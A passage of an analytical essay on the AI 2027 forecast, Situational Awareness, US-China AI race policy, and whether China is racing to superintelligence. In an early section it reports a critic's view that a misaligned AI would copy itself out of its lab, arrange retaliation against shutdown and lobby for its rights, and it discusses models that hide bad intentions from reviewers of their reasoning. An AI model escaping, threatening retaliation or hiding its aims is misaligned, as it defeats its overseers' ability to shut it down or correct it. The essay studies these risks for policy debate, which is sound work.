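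### "Wildly optimistic miracles"

MIRI, where Larsen used to work, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Harms wrote for himself, not for MIRI. He has told lots of people to read *AI 2027*, and he agrees that humanity will probably lose control of its future within a few years. But he considers the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and thinks the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He accepts that the authors didn't mean the slowdown ending to be realistic, but suspects it is even less realistic than they think. He wants people to understand it as an exercise in hope.

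Harms also objects that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain can shut Agent-4 down because it has never left the company's datacentres. *AI 2027* explains that Agent-4 stays because escaping would be risky and because an AI that seems well behaved will get to design its own successor. Harms replies that an AI which knew the story would expect the committee to act against it. He thinks it would copy itself elsewhere and set up some kind of retaliation in case anyone switched it off. If that failed, he says, it could campaign for its own rights, and several countries would be happy to host it.

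The text gives Harms some support. The authors concede in a footnote that they could be wrong about this, and list several reasons why an AI might try to escape after all. In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 achieves none of its goals because it stays where it is.

Harms also doubts that national leaders would take misalignment so seriously. Because they are used to leading people, Harms expects them to ask for better oversight when they need "a fundamentally different kind of mind". OpenBrain's chief executive proposes a very similar compromise before the vote, and the committee settles for something like it in the race ending. Harms's prediction fits that committee quite well. Whether the committee in the slowdown ending is believable depends on how much you expect public anger and fear to change people's minds.

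I think his most serious objection concerns the repair.

The researchers produce an aligned AI, Safer-2, about three months after the vote. In an appendix, AI Futures Project estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do this without AI help. In the scenario, AIs do most of the thinking, and the humans don't fully trust them.

OpenBrain tries many ways of training a model, reads each model's written reasoning to see what goals it picked up, and keeps adjusting until the goals look right. It takes care not to train the reasoning itself to look nice, but Harms warns that choosing agents because they seem safe is still a case of what he calls "The Most Forbidden Technique". If researchers throw out every model whose reasoning looks bad, they will eventually find one whose reasoning looks good. That model may be safe, or it may have bad intentions that don't show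 up in what it writes. The rest of the happy ending depends on the model being safe.

The last group of miracles involves people getting along. Five rival companies give up their AI projects without a lawsuit. Some members of the new leadership fantasize about taking over the world, but nobody tries it. The committee gives both parties the same access to its AI during a presidential election, which Harms says "smells like hopium". He expects that a country that stops and goes back to weaker models will be overtaken. If both countries stop, he expects that people who want to go faster will take their models elsewhere. He writes that only a global moratorium seems likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard.

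Harms would rather slow down much earlier. He points out that nobody involved in *AI 2027* is more than 95 per cent sure that transformative AI will arrive within twenty years, and he thinks humanity's chances improve a lot if it takes decades. He also thinks researchers can now do useful safety work on existing models, so the old argument that they had to push ahead to find out what the dangers were no longer holds. The only slowdown in the story comes after OpenBrain has built an AI that is better at AI research than any human.

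Despite all this, Harms thinks documents like *AI 2027* help. He agrees that it is very important not to assume that countries must race or can't make binding agreements. But he thinks forecasters should tell the truth, and the race ending looks far truer to him. He argues that people will give up racing only once they all know why it is a bad strategy.

### Does a short pause make racing look survivable?

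Superintelligence arrives only about four months later in the slowdown ending than in the race ending, and those months make the difference between extinction and a golden age. Some critics find this absurd. They argue that if a technology could kill everyone, building it slightly more slowly shouldn't count as a safe path.

The plot after the pause is a bigger problem, because the President and OpenBrain resume racing and all of their gambles succeed. A reader who took the story as a guide to policy would conclude that America should slow down once, when it catches its AI lying, and should own enough chips to retake the lead afterwards. The authors reject that policy, but it is a fair summary of what works in their story.

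The slowdown ending does show that its gambles could fail, and the victory isn't altogether attractive. In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expected even a well-aligned AI to leave power with a small group of tech oligarchs and executive branch officials, an arrangement he thought it fair to call "technofeudalism". In the appendix on who rules the future, AI Futures Project explains that the committee must eventually either surrender its power or use its AI to undermine democracy, in which case it could probably stay in power indefinitely.

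But the main narrative ends with rockets launching and a new age that is "unimaginably amazing in almost every way". Alexander's term doesn't appear there, and the discussion of permanent rule by a committee is in an appendix, so a reader who stops at the end of the story will miss it.

Whether the slowdown ending warns or reassures probably depends on what the reader believed beforehand. For an AI company employee who never expected to slow down, even a four-month pause is a warning, because everyone in the story dies without it. The same ending reassures an official who had been considering a treaty, because America turns one down and does very well. It moves both readers towards favouring a short American pause followed by an American victory.

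### Only the American AI turns out to be safe

No Chinese AI is aligned in either ending. The American AIs are also misaligned at the time of the vote, but in the slowdown ending OpenBrain moves from Safer-1, which is misaligned but transparent, to Safer-2, which is aligned. Critics conclude that the story treats safety and national victory as a single goal, because if only America can build a safe AI, anything that helps America win also helps humanity survive.

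Defenders of *AI 2027* answer that the American AI kills everyone in the race ending. They argue that the danger comes from misalignment, regardless of which country owns the datacentre.

Both are right about the text. There are four possible combinations, and the authors wrote two of them:

| | American AI aligned | American AI misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese AI aligned** | not in the story | not in the story |
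| **Chinese AI misaligned** | slowdown ending: people survive and America dominates | race ending: everyone dies |

The missing combinations would have taught different lessons. Suppose China had slowed down and aligned its AI while America raced ahead with a misaligned one. By the logic of the slowdown ending, the American AI would have betrayed America in exchange for a share of space, and China would have run the world. That story would have shown American readers clearly that winning the race with a misaligned AI is no victory. If both AIs had been aligned, each government would have had an adviser it could trust, which is probably the best setting for a deal that people understand and control.

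AI 2027 explains why China's AI fails without appealing to national character. DeepCent has even less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had in August 2027, and it picks a quick fix under pressure, much as OpenBrain does in the race ending. OpenBrain avoids this failure in the slowdown ending because it has enough computing power to lose a few months and recover.

This answers the charge of simple nationalism, but not a more careful version of the objection. An American official could accept everything the authors believe about misalignment and still finish the scenario wanting tighter export controls and more datacentres.

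The same plot contains an argument against this. American pressure is one of the reasons DeepCent has no time to fix its AI, and the United States then faces a superintelligent Chinese AI that obeys nobody in China. The United States suffers little harm because DeepCent-2 is weaker than Safer-4 and prefers a bargain to a fight. If DeepCent-2 had been slightly stronger, the policy of leaving China no room to slow down could have been a disaster for America as well. The authors never draw this conclusion in the narrative, and few readers are likely to work it out.

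### What a hurried reader would remember

*AI 2027* is long, and many of its qualifications are easy to miss. In *the future is constructed not predicted*, a discussion in the technology magazine Reboot, the writers complain that the *AI 2027* authors' hope of being wrong is "buried in a footnote". They ask why the authors, if they don't want this future, don't draw attention to the points where people could change it.

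The complaint is partly unfair. The statement that the scenario isn't a recommendation is in the main introduction, and the October vote is a point where people could change the future. But only the ten people on a committee get to vote, and everyone else in the story has little influence. In March 2028, in the slowdown ending, most Americans want AI development to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval rating is about minus 20 per cent. The Vice President campaigns on having prevented the company from building dangerous superintelligence. OpenBrain builds superintelligence in April, and he still wins the election.

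The chapter headings are another clue to what readers will remember. Of the fifteen before the vote, two name China ("China Wakes Up" and "China Steals Agent-2"), two more are about national security and geopolitics, and one mentions alignment. Someone who skims the story will probably remember a Chinese theft, a two-month lead and a choice between death and an American victory. It takes closer reading to see that the race itself makes people ignore the warning signs, because this comes out in meetings and memos.

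The same reader will find nothing to suggest that people could negotiate their way out. Even the chapter "A US-China Deal?" ends with both governments doing nothing, and the authors explain in an appendix why they think an agreement could work.

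## How does AI 2027 differ from an insider forecast that argues for winning the race?

Ten months before *AI 2027* came out, Aschenbrenner (2024), another former OpenAI employee, predicted a very similar race in *Situational Awareness* and argued that America must win it. He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, could see what was coming, and he counted himself among them. His essays include a story, with dates, of how the American government takes charge of AI, so they are partly a scenario forecast, but he wrote them to persuade.

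OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking internal information. According to Fortune (2025), he says the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers. He thinks the company really objected to a memo in which he called its defences against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denies this.

### The argument of Situational Awareness

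Aschenbrenner's argument starts from his estimate that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year and that algorithms were improving about as fast, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. Developers were also turning chatbots into agents that could do longer tasks. In four years, OpenAI's models had gone from roughly a preschooler's level to a smart high-school student's. He wrote that another jump of that size made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

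Hundreds of millions of copies of that AI could then do AI research. He expected them to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. At his estimated rate of progress, that would make algorithms about 100,000 times as efficient.

In the *Situational Awareness* chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", Leopold Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage superintelligence could give a country to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and it destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. Superintelligent AI working on weapons could open a similar gap within a year or a few years. It might even defeat nuclear deterrence by finding submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors. If AI improves fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive.

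Aschenbrenner didn't think America's lead was secure. He judged Chinese AI chips to be two or three times worse value than American ones, but making the chips is a small part of the cost of a datacentre. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. It could steal the rest of what it needed, because the labs guarded their secrets badly and someone could explain the key algorithms in an hour-long call. If China stole an AI that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion.

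Aschenbrenner doubted that a start-up could keep Chinese intelligence out, and he didn't want a chief executive in sole command of a weapon like superintelligence. In *The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, the mood in Washington turns sombre around 2026 or 2027. By 2027 or 2028 the leading labs have "voluntarily" merged, Congress is spending trillions, and a few hundred researchers have moved to a secure site. Superintelligence arrives by 2030. The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes this as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. That is somewhat overstated, since he expected something more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing.

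The last step in Aschenbrenner's argument is that America should have a lead large enough to "cash in" part of it for safety. He considered the control of superintelligence an unsolved but solvable problem, and he thought the project might have to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to work on it. A country two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead after such a pause, while a country two months ahead would fall four months behind.

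He called a safety treaty during a close race "fanciful" because a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He argued that America should offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win. China would give up building superintelligence in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim about the government project was "not normative, but descriptive". But he also wrote that if the project is inevitable, "earlier seems better", which gives readers who accept the prediction a reason to help bring it about. Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, objected that the whole narrative gives readers reasons to bring about what it predicts, and that treating AI as a national security issue makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely.

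### Where the two forecasts disagree

| | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed of progress** | AGI around 2027, then a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less | Nine months from a superhuman programmer to superintelligence, all in 2027 |
| **Espionage** | China can steal the algorithms and the AI itself unless the labs improve security very soon | China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 |
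| **Nationalization** | The labs merge into a project under government direction | The President decides against nationalizing OpenBrain, but in the slowdown ending he hands it most of its rivals' computing power |
| **What a lead is for** | Buying time for safety, then setting terms for other countries | Most leaders use it to get further ahead, and OpenBrain spends it on safety only after the 6–4 vote to slow down |
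| **Chance of a deal** | Very small until America is clearly winning | Inspectors could check one, but the two governments never agree until their AIs arrange it |
| **What goes wrong** | China wins, or comes so close that nobody can afford caution | A misaligned AI kills everyone, including the people of the country in the lead |
| **What the reader should do** | Secure the labs, build datacentres in America and prepare for the government project | Debate the forecast and write better ones; the authors endorse neither ending as a plan |

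The forecasts differ only in detail in the first three rows. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts partly by whether they agree on such points. It uses Aschenbrenner's essays as a leading example of a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first to build superintelligence will overpower everyone else. Believers in an "extinction doctrine" expect AI to advance about as fast but don't expect people to keep control of it. The division is useful, but it makes Aschenbrenner sound more confident about control than he was, since he wrote that a failure to control superintelligence could easily be catastrophic.

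Aschenbrenner also anticipated the central decision in *AI 2027*. In *The Project*, he imagines officials with ambiguous evidence about whether their AI is safe. They are considering whether to delay the next training run by three months when they hear that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He doesn't say what they should do. The committee in *AI 2027* faces almost the same question in October 2027, and the scenario follows both choices.

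Aschenbrenner could even read the race ending as support for his advice. OpenBrain loses a model to Chinese spies and is left with a two-month lead, the same lead he described as leaving "no margin at all for safety". The slowdown ending is fairly close to what he wanted, because a single government-backed project gives up its lead to fix its AI and still wins.

AI 2027 and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about whether people with a lead would use it for safety. In AI 2027's race ending, OpenBrain is three months ahead and pulling away, and its leaders see no reason to stop when they are winning. Aschenbrenner thought that a merged project could agree to slow down where competing companies couldn't, and that a government would take the decision more seriously. He didn't explain who would have the authority to stop the project, or what evidence would justify stopping it, and he admitted that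 he was "not confident that a government project would be competent". His view of the stakes also makes restraint harder, because an official who believes that a few months could decide who rules the world will be reluctant to give up six months.

*AI 2027* can't settle whether leaders would use a lead to be careful, because it stipulates how the committee votes. It also doesn't test Aschenbrenner's preferred case, since OpenBrain is only two or three months ahead whenever someone proposes to stop. Leaders with two years to spare might behave better. The story does show that a lead lets people be careful without giving them much reason to be.

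### Who read the essay

Aschenbrenner's essay reached people outside the AI field, which few long documents about AI do. After interviewing more than a dozen people who know him, along with investors and others in Silicon Valley, Fortune reported that policymakers and national security officials had passed the essay around. Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund based on the same ideas, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. The fund buys shares in companies that stand to gain from the AI boom, so he has a financial stake in the build-out he predicted.

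A specialist in AI governance told the magazine that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading labs, and that the forecaster's achievement was to package them. Some AI safety researchers felt betrayed because he had turned their arguments for caution into a pitch to investors. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement complained that talk of a "race to AGI" becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy.

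When Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, first read Aschenbrenner's essay, he thought it was the document that would make some general demand action. By 2025 he feared that people in Washington would use it to argue for speeding up no matter the consequences. Aaronson said that even if Aschenbrenner didn't believe in that, "his essay will be used by people who do".

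This is good evidence that influential people read the essay, but *Fortune* names no official who changed a policy because of it. Outside experts also disputed its premises from the start. For example, Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that its case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That date looks less rash now than it did in 2024. The political forecast has done less well so far. The leading American labs are still competing companies at the end of 2026, though Aschenbrenner gave them until 2028 to merge.

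### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed something that sounded much like his project. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission advises Congress and can't make policy itself. All 12 members approved the report, which listed this proposal among the ten most important of its 32 recommendations.

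The Commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and asked for a defence rating that would give the project national priority. It defined AGI as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, a definition closer to superintelligence. Martina and Tong (2024) noted in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the Commission gave no specific investment strategies.

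Aschenbrenner may have influenced the Commission's recommendation. He had predicted that officials would be asking about an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027, and the twelve commissioners recommended one in 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project might work, credits his essay with bringing the idea into the mainstream and cites the Commission's recommendation as one of the growing calls for government involvement.

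But the link is only an inference. According to the same study, people in Silicon Valley had been discussing a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, so the commissioners could have picked up the idea elsewhere. The report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, lists its sources as a hearing, consultations with experts and open-source research. The Commission held that hearing on 1 February 2024, four months before the essay came out, but the consultations and research may have continued later, since the report is current to October.

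Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, gave his reasons in an interview with Axios (2025). He had told them to assume that China could surprise America at any time, and not to count on intelligence agencies for a warning. He doesn't mention Aschenbrenner in the published excerpt. When the interviewer asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese.

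The recommendation calls for a race and public money, but says nothing about using a lead to improve safety. Either the commissioners got the idea from Aschenbrenner and left out the part that was supposed to make racing safe, or the case for a race was already attractive enough in Washington without his influence.

Its immediate effect was small. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to superintelligence was gaining influence in American politics but had not yet much changed military or industrial policy. Most politicians still wanted a general technological advantage over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

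### The Manhattan Trap

In their reply to Aschenbrenner, Katzke and Futerman accept his premises that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that if both premises are true, racing exposes a country to war, loss of control over its AI and the end of its democracy.

War is a danger because an American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, which would give China good reason to attack American datacentres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. China might hold back if it didn't understand what was coming, but then it wouldn't be racing and America would have no need to. America would also find it very hard to hide a project that size. China might hold back if it thought it could win, but that would mean a close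 race with no time for safety. Better security wouldn't solve the problem, because shutting out the Chinese spies who help China keep up would give it more reason to use force.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a larger American lead gives China a stronger motive to attack. He acknowledges the danger in a footnote, predicting a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's datacentres before the enemy gains an insurmountable lead. His proposed deal is partly meant to prevent a desperate attack, but America would offer it only once victory was clear, and China might attack before then.

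A motive for war doesn't make war certain, because America's nuclear weapons still deter China until superintelligence exists. An attack would risk a catastrophe now to avoid a defeat that might never come. Katzke and Futerman point to a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly resorted to military conflict. A few of AI Futures Project's exercises also ended in a world war, but neither ending of *AI 2027* is a world war. The published story may therefore make an American victory look safer than the exercises did.

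Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely loss of control is. They point out that an AI able to defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its own makers if it stopped obeying them. Such an AI would also have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive advantage, because otherwise other countries could keep up. The faster it improves, the less time researchers have to develop new ways of controlling it. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the risk is higher than it would otherwise be, so an official who started out thinking the risk was tiny could accept the argument and still want to race.

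The threat to democracy comes from the few people who control the AI, who would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies. Aschenbrenner answers that American institutions have restrained the government for centuries, partly because generals can refuse illegal orders, and that he trusts those institutions more than he trusts a company. But an American president with a perfectly obedient robot army wouldn't need the generals' consent, and Aschenbrenner himself warns that such an army would free a Chinese dictator from any fear of a coup.

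Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table has to list the second country's points first for this to work.)

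Suppose a country thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is *p*. On average, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than one in nine. This is why they think even inspections that are far from perfect could make an agreement possible.

The result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to racing alone. If that score were 9, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. If it were above 10, racing would be better whatever the rival does. War, loss of control and the end of democracy are reasons to keep the score low, but someone who expects to build a safe AI and win without a fight will set it much higher. Katzke and Futerman show that racing is dangerous on Aschenbrenner's premises, but not that every government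 that shares those premises would prefer restraint.

They also need inspections to work. They expect a superintelligence project to require enormous datacentres that other countries can easily observe, but they concede this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips. Aschenbrenner expected AI research to make algorithms about 100,000 times as efficient within a year. If he was right, a treaty based on watching the largest datacentres would have to be in force before that year began.

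Another of their examples shows why a frightened government might race anyway. Suppose America sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. Building it is then the smaller risk, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a government concerned with its own survival would go ahead. The example leaves out war and the threat to democracy, which could make holding back the better choice. So would an estimate below 10 per cent for China. Aschenbrenner didn't try to estimate that chance, and thought America should simply assume it would face an all-out Chinese effort.

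## Is China racing to superintelligence as the scenarios assume?

Aschenbrenner told America to assume it would face an all-out Chinese effort to build superintelligence. Kuiken, who proposed the Manhattan Project recommendation, started from a similar premise, telling Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". If both governments are racing, a race scenario describes an existing race, but if only one is, the scenario misrepresents the other, and officials who act on it may draw that country into the race.

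*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both predict that China will start racing, and they are more careful on this point than many of the people who cite them. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary stays out of the race until mid-2026. Aschenbrenner discusses what could happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes" (quoted in Amadori and colleagues). Most of the evidence that China isn't racing comes from 2024 and 2025, so it can't refute a prediction that China will start later, but it counts against people who said the race was already on.

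### The case that the race is an American story

Jacob Helberg, a member of the U.S.-China Commission, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely disputes this in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), which came out the same day as the Commission's call for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. He writes that the Commission's report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where it recommends that America race to build it. He also found some basic errors. The commissioners referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model.

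People who think China is racing often cite its 2017 national AI plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Lovely compares the plan's target for that year, an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $190 billion by his conversion), with a commercial forecast that put China's AI market at $155 billion and America's at $224 billion. China could therefore beat the forecast, meet its target and still be behind. Lovely reads this as ordinary industrial ambition. But the plan predates ChatGPT by five years and isn't much of a guide to what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, let alone now.

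Lovely compares the race story to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and America had dozens. Lovely objects that the commissioners offered no evidence that China is racing, though he doesn't claim to know that it isn't.

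The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied with a report from Steve Hsu, who had been meeting investors, researchers and officials in China. Hsu has talked up Chinese science for years, but he found no interest in an AI arms race. Nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars on a single training run without enthusiastic support from the very top. People were quietly confident that China could let the Americans go first, catch up a few years later and make the money, as the carmaker BYD did after Tesla. These are one traveller's impressions, and they support *AI 2027* in one respect, because Hsu also thought China could do world-class follow-up work once the government set a clear target. That is roughly what happens in the story after the General Secretary changes his mind.

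Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, goes further than Lovely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he examines the claim that China is racing America to superintelligence and the lasting dominance that would follow, and concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He considers it plausible that the leading country could at some point make its advantage permanent, but he regards what Americans believe about Chinese intentions as fiction.

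Ó hÉigeartaigh set out his evidence on Chinese policy with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025). Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought current methods probably wouldn't reach it. The leadership hadn't made AGI a national target. It wanted AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports, so it subsidized data and computing power for businesses of all sizes. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a large investment in a Manhattan-style project.

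They also point to Chinese work on safety. A government-backed association launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and it proposed international cooperation against serious AI risks. Such official statements are easy to make. Stronger evidence that China isn't racing is that Chinese companies often publish their best models for anyone to download, because a country that expected a few months' lead to decide who rules the world would have a strong reason to keep such models secret.

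*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, May 2026), by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, updates the argument. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 does commit the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this is cautious language for such a document. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that change a whole economy without giving one country a decisive victory. The Chinese term for AGI, which translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", also sounds more modest than the English one.

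The claim that China is racing has also been useful to American companies. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions from the government to match it. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead. The claim may still be true, and Transformer accepts that some of the people making it believe it, but officials who first heard about the Chinese project from a company asking for money had good reason to check.

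### Evidence that China may be racing after all

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) argues the opposing case. It traces the policy to 2018, when Xi Jinping led a Politburo session that treated frontier AI breakthroughs as a source of national power. Beijing and other local governments have run AGI programmes since 2020. The paper argues that China wants both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption, and that each supports the other. On this account, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe half of the strategy correctly but treat it as the whole strategy.

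The Jamestown Foundation claims that China's AI+ plan of August 2025 wrote "AGI-linked targets" into the country's modernization goals, while Transformer reports that the plan never mentions AGI. Both can be right if the targets are for things an analyst associates with AGI, but then the link is the analyst's interpretation, which is much weaker evidence than an explicit AGI target would be. The local programmes are harder to dismiss, since governments don't usually fund research they think is pointless, but they still fall well short of a national race to superintelligence.

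The clearest Chinese statements about pursuing AGI come from companies. Amadori and colleagues cite Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who has made AGI the company's primary objective. Wu has also named superintelligence as the goal, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, talks about AGI too. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, treats the two men as exceptions and writes in a Brookings analysis that Chinese developers mostly compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. In his newsletter post *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Chan is puzzled that Beijing seems not to care about the AI race that preoccupies Washington, since Chinese and American officials have similar views of what is at stake in quantum computing, fusion and space.

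His comparison helps answer the objection that Beijing might be hiding its real aims. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that China's internal policy debates are closed to outsiders, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive drafts of rules. A secret decision to race would leave few traces in either. But Beijing is open about wanting to lead in those other technologies, so it would need a special reason to hide this ambition. One possible reason is that announcing a race to superintelligence might provoke the Americans.

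Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they note an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues point to the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, in support for AI, though bank finance for an industry can go to factory robots as easily as to training runs. By comparison, America's four largest cloud companies had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone, by Chan's count.

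Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and fewer technology controls now than in the nuclear arms race. That could change even if nobody in Beijing wants a race to superintelligence, and the two countries could end up in one that neither government planned. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls prompt Chinese retaliation, America tightens its controls further, and China looks for leverage elsewhere, perhaps over Taiwan.

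Some of the people most worried about Chinese AI don't describe China as racing to superintelligence either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank whose experts favour tight controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes examines how either country might gain or lose power as AGI emerges, not whether Beijing has made AGI its goal. At an online event, Stokes said American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI effort, including strikes on datacentres. He would hardly need to give that advice if the agencies had already found such a project.

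His colleagues take a similar view. The CNAS newsletter *Sharper* (2026) says both governments treat AI as a strategic priority but are pursuing "dramatically different strategies". Daniel Remler, another CNAS expert, thinks Chinese AI is a serious threat to American security, but he wants policymakers to measure that threat directly and stop thinking in terms of an "AI race". So someone can be hawkish about Chinese AI without believing that both governments are racing to superintelligence.

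### "China Wakes Up" and the record to December 2026

*AI 2027* made specific predictions about China in its chapter "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026. Enough time has passed to check them, except for the completed merger of China's AI companies, which was predicted to take about a year and so isn't due until 2027.

| Forecast in *AI 2027* | What has happened | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| China begins to nationalize AI research in mid-2026 | The leading developers are still separate companies, and Zhipu AI has sold shares to the public | No sign of it |
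| The companies pool their work, and the best researchers join DeepCent | CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced AI | No sign of it, though the merger isn't due until 2027 |
| One secure site receives more than 80 per cent of new AI chips | Transformer found no concerted move to centralize computing power by May 2026, and no such site has come to light since | No sign of it |
| China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power | About 15 per cent in November 2025, according to Chivvis and Kahl | Close |
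| DeepCent trails by about six months | About six months in November 2025, according to Chivvis and Kahl | Close |

The figures from late 2025 come from Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under President Biden, speaking on the podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025). He estimated that about 75 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power was in the United States or controlled by American cloud companies. China's best home-made chips were 60 to 70 per cent as good as the ones Nvidia was making in 2022, so *AI 2027* if anything understated the gap when it put Chinese chips three years behind. Since then, Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell China its more powerful H200 chips, which should raise China's share, while the huge American building programme should lower it. The 12 per cent forecast looks good but is not confirmed for mid-2026.

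Kahl thought Chinese models were probably six months behind those of the leading American labs, down from one or two years not long before. His estimate matches the figure in *AI 2027*, although he gave it about half a year before the date of the forecast, and China had come that close without merging its companies.

The gap that matters in AI 2027 is between each country's best project, including any secret ones. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, and real companies also have unreleased models. Kahl was comparing released models, so the gap between the best projects may be larger or smaller than his comparison suggests.

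A short gap may also depend on American models being available to copy. CNAS describes "adversarial distillation", in which Chinese developers use unauthorized access to American models to train their own. A developer that learns this way can stay close behind the leader without being able to overtake it. If American companies withheld their best models, as OpenBrain does, such a developer would have less to learn from and might fall further behind.

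A gap in months also matters more when progress speeds up. At the 1.7-fold speed-up that AI Futures Project estimated in November, a six-month gap equals about ten months of progress at the old pace. Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not show what Beijing wants, because a government content to copy the Americans cheaply would also stay close behind.

*AI 2027* has predicted China's capabilities well but, so far, its government's decisions badly. The two are connected in the scenario, where DeepCent can threaten OpenBrain in 2027 because the state has given it nearly all of China's AI chips. If seven Chinese developers instead shared 15 per cent of the world's computing power equally, each would have about 2 per cent, while Dean expected the leading American company to have 15–20 per cent by the end of 2027. With its computing power divided, China would find it harder to keep up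 once research depended on running huge numbers of AIs, and an American company would then risk less by pausing.

The merger may not come on schedule, because Chinese researchers disagree about how to reach AGI. Several prominent ones believe that AI must first learn to act in the physical world, for instance through robots, and American Affairs reports that this view, known as embodied AI, has made it into the new Five-Year Plan. A government that isn't sure which method will work has less reason to send most of its chips to one site. *AI 2027* could still be right but early. Six months is a short delay for a decision of that size, and outsiders might not hear about the decision immediately.

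### Three races with one name

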